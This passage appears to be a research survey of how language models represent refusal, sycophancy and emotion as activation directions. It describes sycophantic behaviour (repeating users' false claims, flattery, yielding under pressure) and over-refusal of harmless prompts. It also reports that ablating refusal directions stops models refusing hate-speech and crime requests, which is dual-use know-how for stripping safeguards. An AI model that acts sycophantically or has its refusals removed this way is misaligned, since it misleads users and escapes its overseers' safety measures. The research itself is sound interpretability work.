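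Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new activations from what remains. Suppose the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, so an activation of (4, 2) becomes (4, 4). Ablating the first direction beforehand turns (4, 2) into (0, 2), which the layer leaves unchanged, so the second coordinate is 2 instead of 4. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference. Ablating a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and vice versa.

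They therefore propose a stricter standard, under which two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. By penalising changes in this similarity during training, they found several directions that came close to the standard and still controlled refusal much better than random vectors, though each new direction was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions at once had a larger effect than ablating one, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

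This is good evidence that several partly separate signals contribute to the refusal of harmful requests. It is less clear whether they are distinct mechanisms, because the training used the same target replies for every direction, and the single sum in the example would also produce separate contributions that add up. All the prompts concerned safety, so these directions do not correspond to different reasons for refusing.

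### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, assembled 11 sets of prompts from four datasets to study different reasons for refusal. Six sets concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that a model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat it as a human being. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. For each set, they computed the difference between the mean activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B on 32 prompts that call for refusal and on 32 harmless ones.

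Different samples from the same set gave nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. Directions from different sets were less similar, and Joad and colleagues describe similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical for Gemma. The 55 pairs in their published matrix have a median of 0.57 and range from −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. The directions form two clusters by reason for refusing, safety and non-safety. The seven safety directions, counting XSTest, have an average similarity of 0.71 with each other. The four non-safety directions average 0.64, and pairs with one from each cluster average 0.42.

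The clusters don't simply reflect subject matter. A language model sorted the prompts into 18 subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11 sets. Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions and steered Gemma with them. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings changed the count by 7 or fewer, and two moved it the wrong way. These results support Joad and colleagues' view that the directions mainly track the reason for refusal, but less strongly than they suggest.

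The size of the similarities is hard to interpret because ten of the 11 directions start from the same set of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless corner would then meet at 60°, giving a cosine of 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common. The XSTest direction, which has its own harmless prompts, has an average similarity of only 0.12 with the four non-safety directions.

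Template tokens add a second difficulty. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the activations just before the reply in four other models effectively vary in only 8 to 15 dimensions, so cosines between unrelated directions are much larger there than the full number of dimensions suggests. In three of the models, the 95th percentile of chance values was 0.41 to 0.51. The contrast between the clusters is therefore more informative than any single similarity of about 0.5.

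### The same trade-off from every direction

Joad and colleagues next steered each model along each direction. Their test set had 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. The model had previously handled half of each hundred wrongly. The table shows their results for Gemma, averaged within each cluster.

| Steering strength | Safety directions: should refuse / harmless | Non-safety directions: should refuse / harmless |
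|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% / 24% refused | 93% / 22% refused |
| 30 | 98% / 65% refused | 94% / 39% refused |
| 60 | 100% / 99% refused | 97% / 63% refused |
| 100 | 100% / 100% refused | 99% / 93% refused |

Safety and non-safety directions give almost the same trade-off between correct refusals and refusals of harmless prompts, but the non-safety directions need about twice the strength. Safety directions at strength 30 and non-safety directions at strength 60 both make the model refuse about 97% of the prompts it should refuse, but also nearly two-thirds of the harmless ones. No direction makes the model better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, and at high strength every direction makes it refuse almost everything.

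The one clear exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests. With it, Qwen refused 50% of the prompts that called for a refusal and 47% of the harmless ones, so the direction had little effect. The refusal rate without steering is also uncertain. Joad and colleagues built the test set so that an unsteered model would refuse half of the harmless prompts, but Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of them at the lowest steering strength.

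### What remains after ablation

If one direction controlled all refusals, ablating it should stop them all. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety refusals and tested the models on 47 prompts from each of the 11 sets, all of which Gemma had originally refused. Gemma stopped refusing prompts about hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety sets. Llama and Qwen mostly refused 30% to 50% of the prompts in those sets, apart from 11% and 15% for incomplete requests. The Gemma results are the clearest because the prompts were chosen by Gemma's own refusals, and the other two models might have answered some of them even without the ablation. The ablation did not stop all safety refusals either, as Llama still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety set.

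Steering and ablation lead to different conclusions about how a model represents refusal because several signals can each cause it. Adding any one of these signals can make the model refuse, but removing one leaves the others in place, so the model can still refuse.

The refusals also share something, since ablating the safety direction removed more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals. Joad and colleagues look for this common part with a single direction estimated from all 11 sets together. In their summary table, this direction removes 70% to 87% of refusals, but in the detailed tables those figures belong to directions estimated from other selections of prompts. The direction from all 11 sets removed 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts. The results of ablation also depended on how the team estimated a direction. One direction from general safety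 prompts removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, although the safety direction in the first test had removed nearly all refusals in several sets.

### Shared and specialised latents

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for a part common to the refusal directions. For each set of prompts, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Steering Gemma or Llama along the average direction of the top ten latents produced much the same trade-off as before, while random latents had a much weaker effect. When they rebuilt the activations from refusal latents alone, the results had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original refusal directions.

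The lists of latents overlapped heavily. Of the top 1,000 latents for each set in Gemma, any two sets shared between 731 and 977 at the three layers tested. Joad and colleagues report that 878 to 893 latents appeared on all 11 lists, which is impossible, because at each layer some pairs of lists share fewer than 800. Overlap among the top 1,000 is also weak evidence that the sets share the latents that matter for steering, which used only ten.

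Besides this shared core, other latents appeared for only one or a few kinds of refusal. Some were active on requests to write harassment, others on requests to transcribe audio or to predict exact future events. However, these descriptions came from GPT-4, which labelled each latent based on the prompts that activated it most. Given the combined data, GPT-4 described one latent as being about public messages meant to cause harm. Given only prompts beyond the studied model's abilities, it described the same latent as being about unsupported media. Such a latent may represent something general about refusal, with the label reflecting the examples. The evidence that different kinds of refusal share latents is therefore stronger than the evidence for what each latent means.

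### How the wording changes

The 11 directions differ most visibly in the refusals they produce. Joad and colleagues steered the models on harmful prompts and had another language model classify the replies. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals that all cited the model's nature or limits. The direction for incomplete requests produced complaints about unclear wording in 76% of replies, and the safety directions mostly produced ethical objections. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced ethical objections.

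Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested whether a direction could change only the wording of a refusal. They gave Gemma-2-9B harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as "What is your exact system prompt?". They first trained two linear classifiers, one to separate each kind of request from ordinary questions. The classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, an angle of about 75°. Because the classifiers were trained on only ten prompts of each kind, this angle is weak evidence without the steering results.

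The steering direction was the difference in means between harmful and ordinary prompts. It was added while Gemma processed ten questions about itself, most of which Gemma already refused to answer. At the highest strength, the rate of words and phrases such as "dangerous", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. Gemma still refused over 80% of the questions, but it now described revealing its system prompt as "irresponsible and harmful" instead of calling the prompt confidential. Because the word list includes "I cannot provide", part of the increase reflects stock phrasing rather than talk of danger.

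The wording of individual replies changed by degrees as the strength increased. The middle half of the replies had 2.0 to 4.0 safety terms per 100 tokens at strength 0.5, 5.8 to 9.3 at strength 1, and 9.7 to 11.5 at strength 2. Since replies were about 50 tokens long, that is roughly one or two terms, then three to five, then five or six. A refusal can evidently mix the two styles, because if each reply had switched outright from one to the other, replies at a low strength would have had either few safety terms or many. Ten prompts make a small sample, but the spread across replies would show switching that an average could hide.

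The reverse experiment produced a smaller absolute increase. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful prompts raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harm direction carries information about wording and that the self-reference direction mostly doesn't. However, the two experiments used different word lists, and the second increase was proportionally larger. The smaller Gemma-2-2B gave similar results, with an angle of about 74° and a rise in safety terms from 1.72 to 6.37.

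The two directions can also affect whether Gemma refuses at all. When Khindkar and Povarova suppressed the latents most associated with harmful prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 100% to 55% on harmful prompts and stayed at 100% on questions about the model. Suppressing the self-reference latents reduced the refusal rate to 35% on questions about the model and to 95% on harmful prompts.

### Recognising harm and refusing

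Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction estimated from harmful and harmless prompts may represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by including harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether the activations for these mistakes were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for accepted harmless ones.

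At the last token of the instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, so harmful requests lay together whether or not the model went on to accept them. At the last template token, just before the reply, activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, so accepted harmful requests lay with accepted harmless ones. The difference in means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides.

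Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

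This shows that the two directions do different things, but it doesn't prove that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement intact. In the slides, adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb makes the model answer "No", which here means that the request could not cause harm. Refusals also typically begin with "No", so the direction apparently favours words of refusal whatever the question. In reply to a reader of their online summary, Zhao and colleagues accept that the direction may produce refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

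The harmfulness direction has a similar problem, because it may partly reflect how a request ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the last token of the instruction explained where prompts fell along this direction in 71 of 75 training runs. The similarity between the two directions also varies by layer. *HARC* (2026) found them closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in the late ones, so a single similarity figure such as 0.1 doesn't describe a whole model.

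Reblitz-Richardson asked what information the refusal decision depends on. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied activation from one request to its partner, only along directions that represent moral content, and measured how far the refusal signal and the model's moral judgement shifted. The copying covered one direction at first and 16 by the end.

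Copying all 16 directions shifted the moral judgement 66% as much as an unrestricted copy did. It shifted the refusal signal only 24% as much, and this shift stopped growing after the first three directions. Copying a single harm direction shifted the refusal signal 33% as much. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal, and not on most of the moral information that the model uses in its judgements. The sample was too small to settle this, as the confidence interval for the difference between the two measures included zero.

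Other model families gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying moral content shifted refusal by 85% and judgement by 79%, while the harm direction alone shifted refusal by 59%, so refusal depended on much more than harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying moral content shifted refusal by 54% and the harm direction alone shifted it by 38%, but with 19 pairs the result was inconclusive. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, refusal correlated with harm, but Reblitz-Richardson did not run the copying test. The harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular there too, with a cosine of 0.16. Recognising harm and refusing are thus separate in several families, but the connection between them varies.

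### Is refusal a dial with categories attached?

These findings suggest that the decision to refuse is a single graded quantity and the reason for refusing is a category, though support for both claims is mixed. The wording of a refusal is not categorical, because Khindkar and Povarova could change it gradually.

The steering results suggest that many signals lead to refusal. Steering a model's emotional arousal or its persona also changes how often it refuses. But researchers have not found one internal quantity that rises before every refusal. Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that Gemma wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The direction separating these two groups had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual refusal direction, although each direction was fairly stable across samples. The two should have been much more similar if the usual direction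 measured the decision itself. It seems instead to combine refusing with the presence of a harmful request.

The evidence that the decision to refuse is graded is weaker still. Joad's response curves rise smoothly, but they average yes-or-no results across prompts, so each prompt could still switch abruptly between complying and refusing at a different point. None of these studies plots the probability of refusal for individual prompts. The clusters that Zhao's team found don't show whether the decision is graded either, because the team built them from requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

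Tests with graded inputs have so far given little support to the idea that refusal is a simple scale. On a small set of requests of increasing severity, OLMo-3's refusal rates were 0%, 17%, 0% and 17%. With finely graded pairs in Llama, copying activations from the more harmful request raised the refusal signal in 81% of cases, but copying from the less harmful one lowered it only about half the time. If refusal were a simple scale, copying should work in both directions. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that an earlier layer has already determined that Llama will refuse, so a later change toward the less harmful request has no consistent effect.

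A model can partly refuse a request. Three members of Joad's team labelled 450 replies to XSTest prompts as refusals or answers, and disagreed on about 11% of them. The disputed replies included requests for clarification and replies that stated a limitation and then gave partial help. In Khindkar and Povarova's experiment, suppressing the self-reference latents reduced outright refusals of questions about the model from 65% to 40%, while evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%. The model could produce partial refusals by combining a few separate kinds of reply rather than by having an intermediate level of refusal.

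Reasons for refusal look the most like categories. Directions for the same kind of refusal are almost identical across samples, while those for different kinds have a similarity of at most 0.92. But researchers chose the prompts to fit kinds that the datasets had already defined. A request can be both harmful and incomplete, and these experiments don't test whether activations for such requests fall in one cluster, the other, or between them. The evidence so far supports several overlapping directions that can each lead to refusal, but it doesn't show that the reasons are separate states.

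## Sycophancy as several separate directions

Sycophancy covers a wider range of behaviour than refusal. A model can repeat a user's mistake, flatter the user, drop a correct answer under pressure, or endorse an opinion it had declined to share. Many studies measure only one of these. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), for example, uses the term only for a switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one. If all these behaviours lie along one direction, reducing one should reduce the rest.

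### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks, answering 5 is sycophantic agreement, because the model repeats a false claim. If the user says 6 and the model answers 6, the agreement is genuine. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right, so one reply can contain both praise and sycophantic agreement. Because praise has no correct answer to check against, the team introduced the user as a mathematics professor, for whom compliments on simple subtraction are plainly excessive.

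A model might also repeat a false claim because it can't answer the question correctly. To exclude this, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered reliably when the user gave no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. The questions came from nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. For each behaviour, the team took the difference between the mean activation at the end of replies that showed it and the mean at the end of all other replies.

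In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Their similarity then fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30 onward. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

A classification test on Llama 3.3 70B also showed that the model represents agreement with the user in earlier layers than it represents whether that agreement is warranted. In early layers, the test misclassified only 38 of 20,000 agreeing replies as disagreement, but it correctly identified agreement as warranted or unwarranted just 53% of the time. In late layers, it did so 93% of the time.

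### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered along each direction on questions they had not used to estimate it. They subtracted the genuine-agreement direction instead of adding it, because the unsteered models already agreed with every true claim. Each cell in the table gives the change in the target behaviour, then the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, in percentage points averaged over all layers.

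| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The target behaviour always changed several times as much as the others. But the team measured praise by having the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, so an agreement direction that left this adjective unchanged might still affect flattery in a longer reply.

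The effects grew steadily with steering strength, but Vennemeyer and colleagues report only strengths 2 and 4 alongside the unsteered model, and they average over questions. As with refusal, these averages can't show whether individual replies change gradually. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) offers better evidence that sycophancy is graded. It used reasoning models' activations to predict how strongly the models leaned towards the user's suggestion at each step, measured as the logarithm of a probability ratio. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This lean may reflect uncertainty about the answer as well as deference to the user.

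Steering had much weaker effects on harder questions. On one set about common misconceptions, without the knowledge filter, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction at strength 32 lowered this by 4.5 points and changed genuine agreement by 0.2 points. In longer conversations where users kept pressing a false belief, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. The two directions increased how often the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

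### One signal for agreement and one for truth

The split between praise and agreement appeared in all five models the team examined and is the more convincing of the two. The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement may have a simpler explanation, because they differ only in whether the answer is true.

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for whether the response agrees with the user and another for whether the response is correct. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 0), genuine agreement (1, 1), correct disagreement (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement (0, 0). With equal numbers of each, subtracting the average of the other three gives the direction (⅔, −⅔) for sycophantic agreement and (⅔, ⅔) for genuine agreement. These directions are perpendicular even though both are built from the same two signals. In an early layer that has not yet computed correctness, the second coordinate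 is always zero, so both directions are (⅔, 0) and their cosine is 1. The cosine therefore falls from 1 to 0 in later layers, close to the observed fall from 0.99 to 0.07.

The same arithmetic predicts the selective effect of steering. Adding (⅔, −⅔) makes the model more inclined to agree and less inclined to be truthful. Both changes make it more likely to repeat a user's false claim, but they largely cancel out when the claim is true, so genuine agreement barely changes.

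Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected out the directions for one behaviour and found that they could still detect the others in later layers. The two-signal account predicts this too, since removing (1, 1) leaves (1, −1) untouched. Their experiments therefore rule out an account with only an agreement signal, but they don't show that sycophantic agreement has its own mechanism. Steering along agreement and truth separately would help to settle whether it does. The truth signal may differ from the one that ordinary truth probes detect, since those probes can miss sycophantic lies.

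The team argues that separating the behaviours with linear methods is enough to reject a single mechanism, but not enough to show that the model represents them linearly. Curved or other non-linear structure could exist alongside the directions they found.

### Facts and opinions

Agreement may divide further, depending on whether the user is disputing a fact or an opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies conversations in which the user pushes back. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it takes a neutral position and then endorses the user's view as its own.

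The steering directions for factual and opinion sycophancy were similar in Gemma-3-12B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma, their cosine similarity was 0.84, and a probe trained on one kind worked almost as well on the other. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and probes transferred less well. A probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.91 on new factual examples but only 0.61 on opinions, while one trained on opinions had 0.92 on opinions and 0.70 on factual examples.

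Even in Llama, opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy are not wholly separate. A probe trained on a mixture of the two scored 0.92 on both, so a single direction can detect them. The opinion vector also moved the rate of factual sycophancy over a range of 11 points, half the factual vector's range, even though the cosine between the two vectors is near zero.

Separate vectors allowed better control than one combined vector. With the combined vector, the lowest rates that Baez and colleagues could reach in Llama without spoiling too many replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two vectors, each set to its own strength, they reached 9% and 7%. Some of this gain may come from having two strengths to tune instead of one.

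Training experiments also suggest that sycophancy has separate components. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides it into two faults, giving in to pressure and ignoring evidence, and trains models with separate rewards for different aspects of their replies. The models' tendency to agree with an answer suggested in the question fell by 15 to 17 points, even though the training data contained no such questions. Excessive validation of the user also fell, but the models did not get better at challenging false premises or resisting moral sycophancy. The paper calls the two faults orthogonal, but these results measure behaviour, not the angle between directions.

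### Personality traits as ingredients

Sycophancy may also be a blend of more basic traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose building it from HEXACO, a psychological model with six broad personality traits. One of their proposed combinations adds the directions for flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts the one for inquisitiveness.

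The first results from Jain and colleagues are only similarities between vectors. They estimated a direction for sycophancy and for each broad personality trait from 200 contrasting pairs, in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to conscientiousness, openness or emotionality. This fits poorly with one of their examples, which approximates sycophancy as agreeableness minus conscientiousness. Sycophancy also resembled honesty-humility, although people who flatter others for gain score low on that trait. They suggest that modesty explains the overlap. They planned to add the combined vectors and see whether models became sycophantic, but had not yet done so, so the proposed combinations of traits remain hypotheses.

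In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the same three researchers, Jain, Yost and Abdullah, distinguished agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They gave 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma-2-9B, each with four different system prompts. Three each described a person with one of these motives, and the fourth described a balanced, honest person. For each situation, they subtracted the activation for the balanced person from the other three, which removed what the four versions had in common.

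A classifier identified the mode perfectly from activations at layer 14 onward, while a language model reading the replies chose correctly among five personalities only 57.8% of the time. The perfect score is unsurprising, because each mode had its own fixed prompt and the activations came from the end of a text that included that prompt. In a more informative version without personality prompts, classifiers identified the mode from the situation alone with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the situations described different kinds of pressure, and the classifiers may have detected those differences in the text, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

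Some of the team's other predictions held up. The approval and conflict-avoidance modes were furthest apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.63, and warmth was closer to each of them. The team mostly failed to find separate components for each mode. Of 96 attention heads, 26 mattered at least 1.5 times as much for warmth as for the other modes, but none was specific to approval or conflict avoidance. The two heads the team had expected to serve those modes had almost no effect.

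Ablating the main directions for any mode caused less than 7% as much disruption as deleting the whole layer's output. Adding eight directions to the neutral activations reproduced 98% of the approval-seeking shift but only 40% of the conflict-avoiding shift, and the 40% figure varied greatly between situations. The team did not try to steer the model from one mode into another.

These modes look more like blends than separate types. All three shift the activations in a common direction, which accounts for about 40% of the variation, with smaller differences between them. As with the reasons for refusal, the distinct clusters may exist only because every prompt described exactly one motive.

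### How much one direction carries

Steering along a direction can effectively change how sycophantic a model is, even if that direction carries only part of what normally makes the model sycophantic. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering along a sycophancy direction at layer 20 lowered the average sycophancy score that another language model gave its responses from 80.2 to 38.7. Nearly all of this effect passed through about 4% of the connections between later components.

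They then measured how much the direction contributes to sycophancy without steering. They ran each question once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be. At layer 20, they replaced part or all of the first run's activations with the matching values from the second, and measured how much this reduced the difference between the runs in the model's preference for a sycophantic answer. Replacing only the component along the direction removed 30% of the difference, replacing everything else removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%.

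Refusal gave a very different result. When the team deleted the 3,000 connections that contributed most to the refusal direction at layer 15, the log-odds of refusal fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the component along that direction raised them to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. The contrast with the 30% for sycophancy exaggerates how much simpler refusal is, because the two tests are not equivalent. The refusal test damaged connections chosen because they feed the refusal direction, so restoring that direction was likely to repair most of the damage. The sycophancy test compared two natural instructions, which can differ in many other ways.

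Steering along a second sycophancy direction, estimated from prompts at layer 15, closed 54.5% of the gap in behaviour between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. The layer-20 direction, estimated from replies, closed 21.0%, and using both closed 74.9%, almost exactly the sum. Neither direction alone therefore captures everything that steering can change. This doesn't prove that the directions have separate mechanisms, because the two interventions also differ in layer and timing.

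Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, give a rough idea of how many dimensions are involved. In each of 23 models, they trained a classifier to select the internal units whose activity best predicted sycophancy, which left 42 to 101 units per model. They then counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variation in those units. The median was eight, but the number ranged from two in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 22 in Qwen3.5-27B. Some of the variation these components capture may have nothing to do with sycophancy, so they can't be counted as separate kinds of sycophancy.

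The leading pattern was similar across models. When Wang and colleagues aligned pairs of models, the best-matching pattern had an average correlation of 0.94, against 0.37 for randomly chosen units. The average across all the patterns they could align was lower, at 0.52. These results are compatible with a widely shared tendency to be sycophantic, with details that vary by model. However, the researchers selected the units using a single label, which favours a common pattern. Their published steering curves are for repetitive text, the other behaviour they studied, so they don't directly test control over sycophancy.

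Further training of Llama-3.1-8B on example replies rotated its subspace for sycophancy by an average of 22° to 25°, while training on preferences between pairs of replies rotated it by about 10°. A direction estimated before training may therefore fit less well afterwards, especially after training on example replies.

### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found that some vectors built for other purposes work nearly as well as a vector built from examples of sycophancy. If sycophancy had one special direction, the sycophancy vector should work much better. They built that vector from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. The other vectors represent general roles and came from a public library, whose makers had subtracted a model's default activations from its activations while it played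 each role.

They tested both on philosophical questions where the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Their sycophancy score is the log-probability of the answer matching the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. The first row of the table shows the score and the share of sycophantic choices without steering, and the other rows show changes from those values.

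| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: score / choices | Qwen 3 32B: score / choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 / 59.7% | 3.00 / 84% |
| Purpose-built | −0.88 / −8.9 points | −1.97 / −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 / −9.6 points | −1.82 / −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 / −8.7 points | −2.27 / −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 / −9.3 points | −1.70 / −4.4 points |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 / +3.0 points | −0.76 / −1.6 points |

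On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in score on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Measured by the model's choices instead, the figures were 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. On Qwen, for example, the Judge vector lowered the score by 1.70 but changed few choices, presumably because many answers started so far on the sycophantic side that they stayed there.

The Gemma result is more convincing, because random vectors of the same length barely affected Gemma's score. On Qwen, random vectors lowered the score by 0.76 on average and varied widely, so some of the reduction may come from disturbing the model at all, regardless of direction. With the Skeptic and Judge vectors, Qwen still gave the correct answer to all 16 factual claims in a small test. Half of those claims were true, so the vectors did not simply make Qwen contradict everything.

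A role's name did not reliably predict how steering towards it would change sycophancy. Steering Gemma towards agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper hardly increased sycophancy. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced it on Gemma, but on Qwen only steering away from those roles did.

Every role vector was nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. On Gemma, the three critical roles had zero or slightly positive similarity to the purpose-built vector, which points towards sycophancy. If the model responded linearly, the part of each critical role vector along that direction would make Gemma slightly more sycophantic or have no effect. The reduction in sycophancy would then have to come almost entirely from the rest of the role vector.

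Separate directions do not necessarily work through separate mechanisms. As with refusal, perpendicular directions can feed into a single decision, and Kelkar and colleagues warn that the low cosine similarities between their vectors do not show that the mechanisms differ. The low similarity between the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise is, by itself, no stronger evidence.

Vennemeyer's steering results are less open to this objection, because their perpendicular directions had different effects. The role vectors had the same effect on the one kind of sycophancy that Kelkar and colleagues measured systematically. They didn't measure praise, so a role might reduce only agreement, or it might change a broader attitude that affects both agreement and praise. Emotional arousal, which also shifts sycophancy, could be another such influence. If the Skeptic vector reduced praise as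 well as agreement with false claims, the two behaviours would have a common cause even though researchers can steer them separately.

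## Emotion as a circular arrangement that shifts refusal and sycophancy

Emotion is the closest to a cycle among the representations that affect a model's behavior. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell proposed that emotions vary in valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and in arousal, from calm to activated. Anger is unpleasant and activated, sadness is unpleasant and calm, and excitement is pleasant and activated. Plotted on these two dimensions, emotions form a rough circle that Russell called the circumplex, with similar emotions next to each other and opposite ones across from each other.

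In Russell's model, the neutral state sits at the centre of the circle and distance from it reflects how intense an emotion is, so points inside the circle have a meaning. This differs from the ring of weekdays, where researchers dispute whether points between the days mean anything. Finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't yet show that the model represents emotion as a loop, because two ordinary graded scales could produce the same plot. It would look round because few emotion words describe a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, neither calm nor activated.

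### Fitting valence and arousal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for valence and arousal scales in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on that emotion's comments and on the neutral ones, measured at the last token. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1.

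They then computed the principal components of the 27 vectors and looked for a combination of components that reproduced the ratings. If z is an emotion's position on the components and y is its rating, ridge regression chooses the weights β that minimise

Σ(z·β − y)² + λ|β|².

The first term measures the error, and the second penalises large weights, which makes it harder to fit 27 points by chance. One regression gave a direction for valence and another gave one for arousal, and the team adjusted the two directions to make them perpendicular.

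In Llama, positions along these directions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The first component alone correlated with valence at 0.89, so valence is close to the main way the emotion vectors differ. Arousal is spread over several components, and a single one correlated with it at only 0.54.

Those figures are for the same 27 emotions that Sun and colleagues used for the fit. As a harder test, they projected Llama's activations for 44,728 English words onto the two directions and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal direction accounts for about 5% of the variation in human arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues respond that arousal depends on context, which an isolated word lacks. Their steering results give them some support, because adding the arousal direction raised the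 arousal of generated text by up to 0.50 on a five-point scale, although subtracting it lowered arousal by only 0.16.

### How round is the circle?

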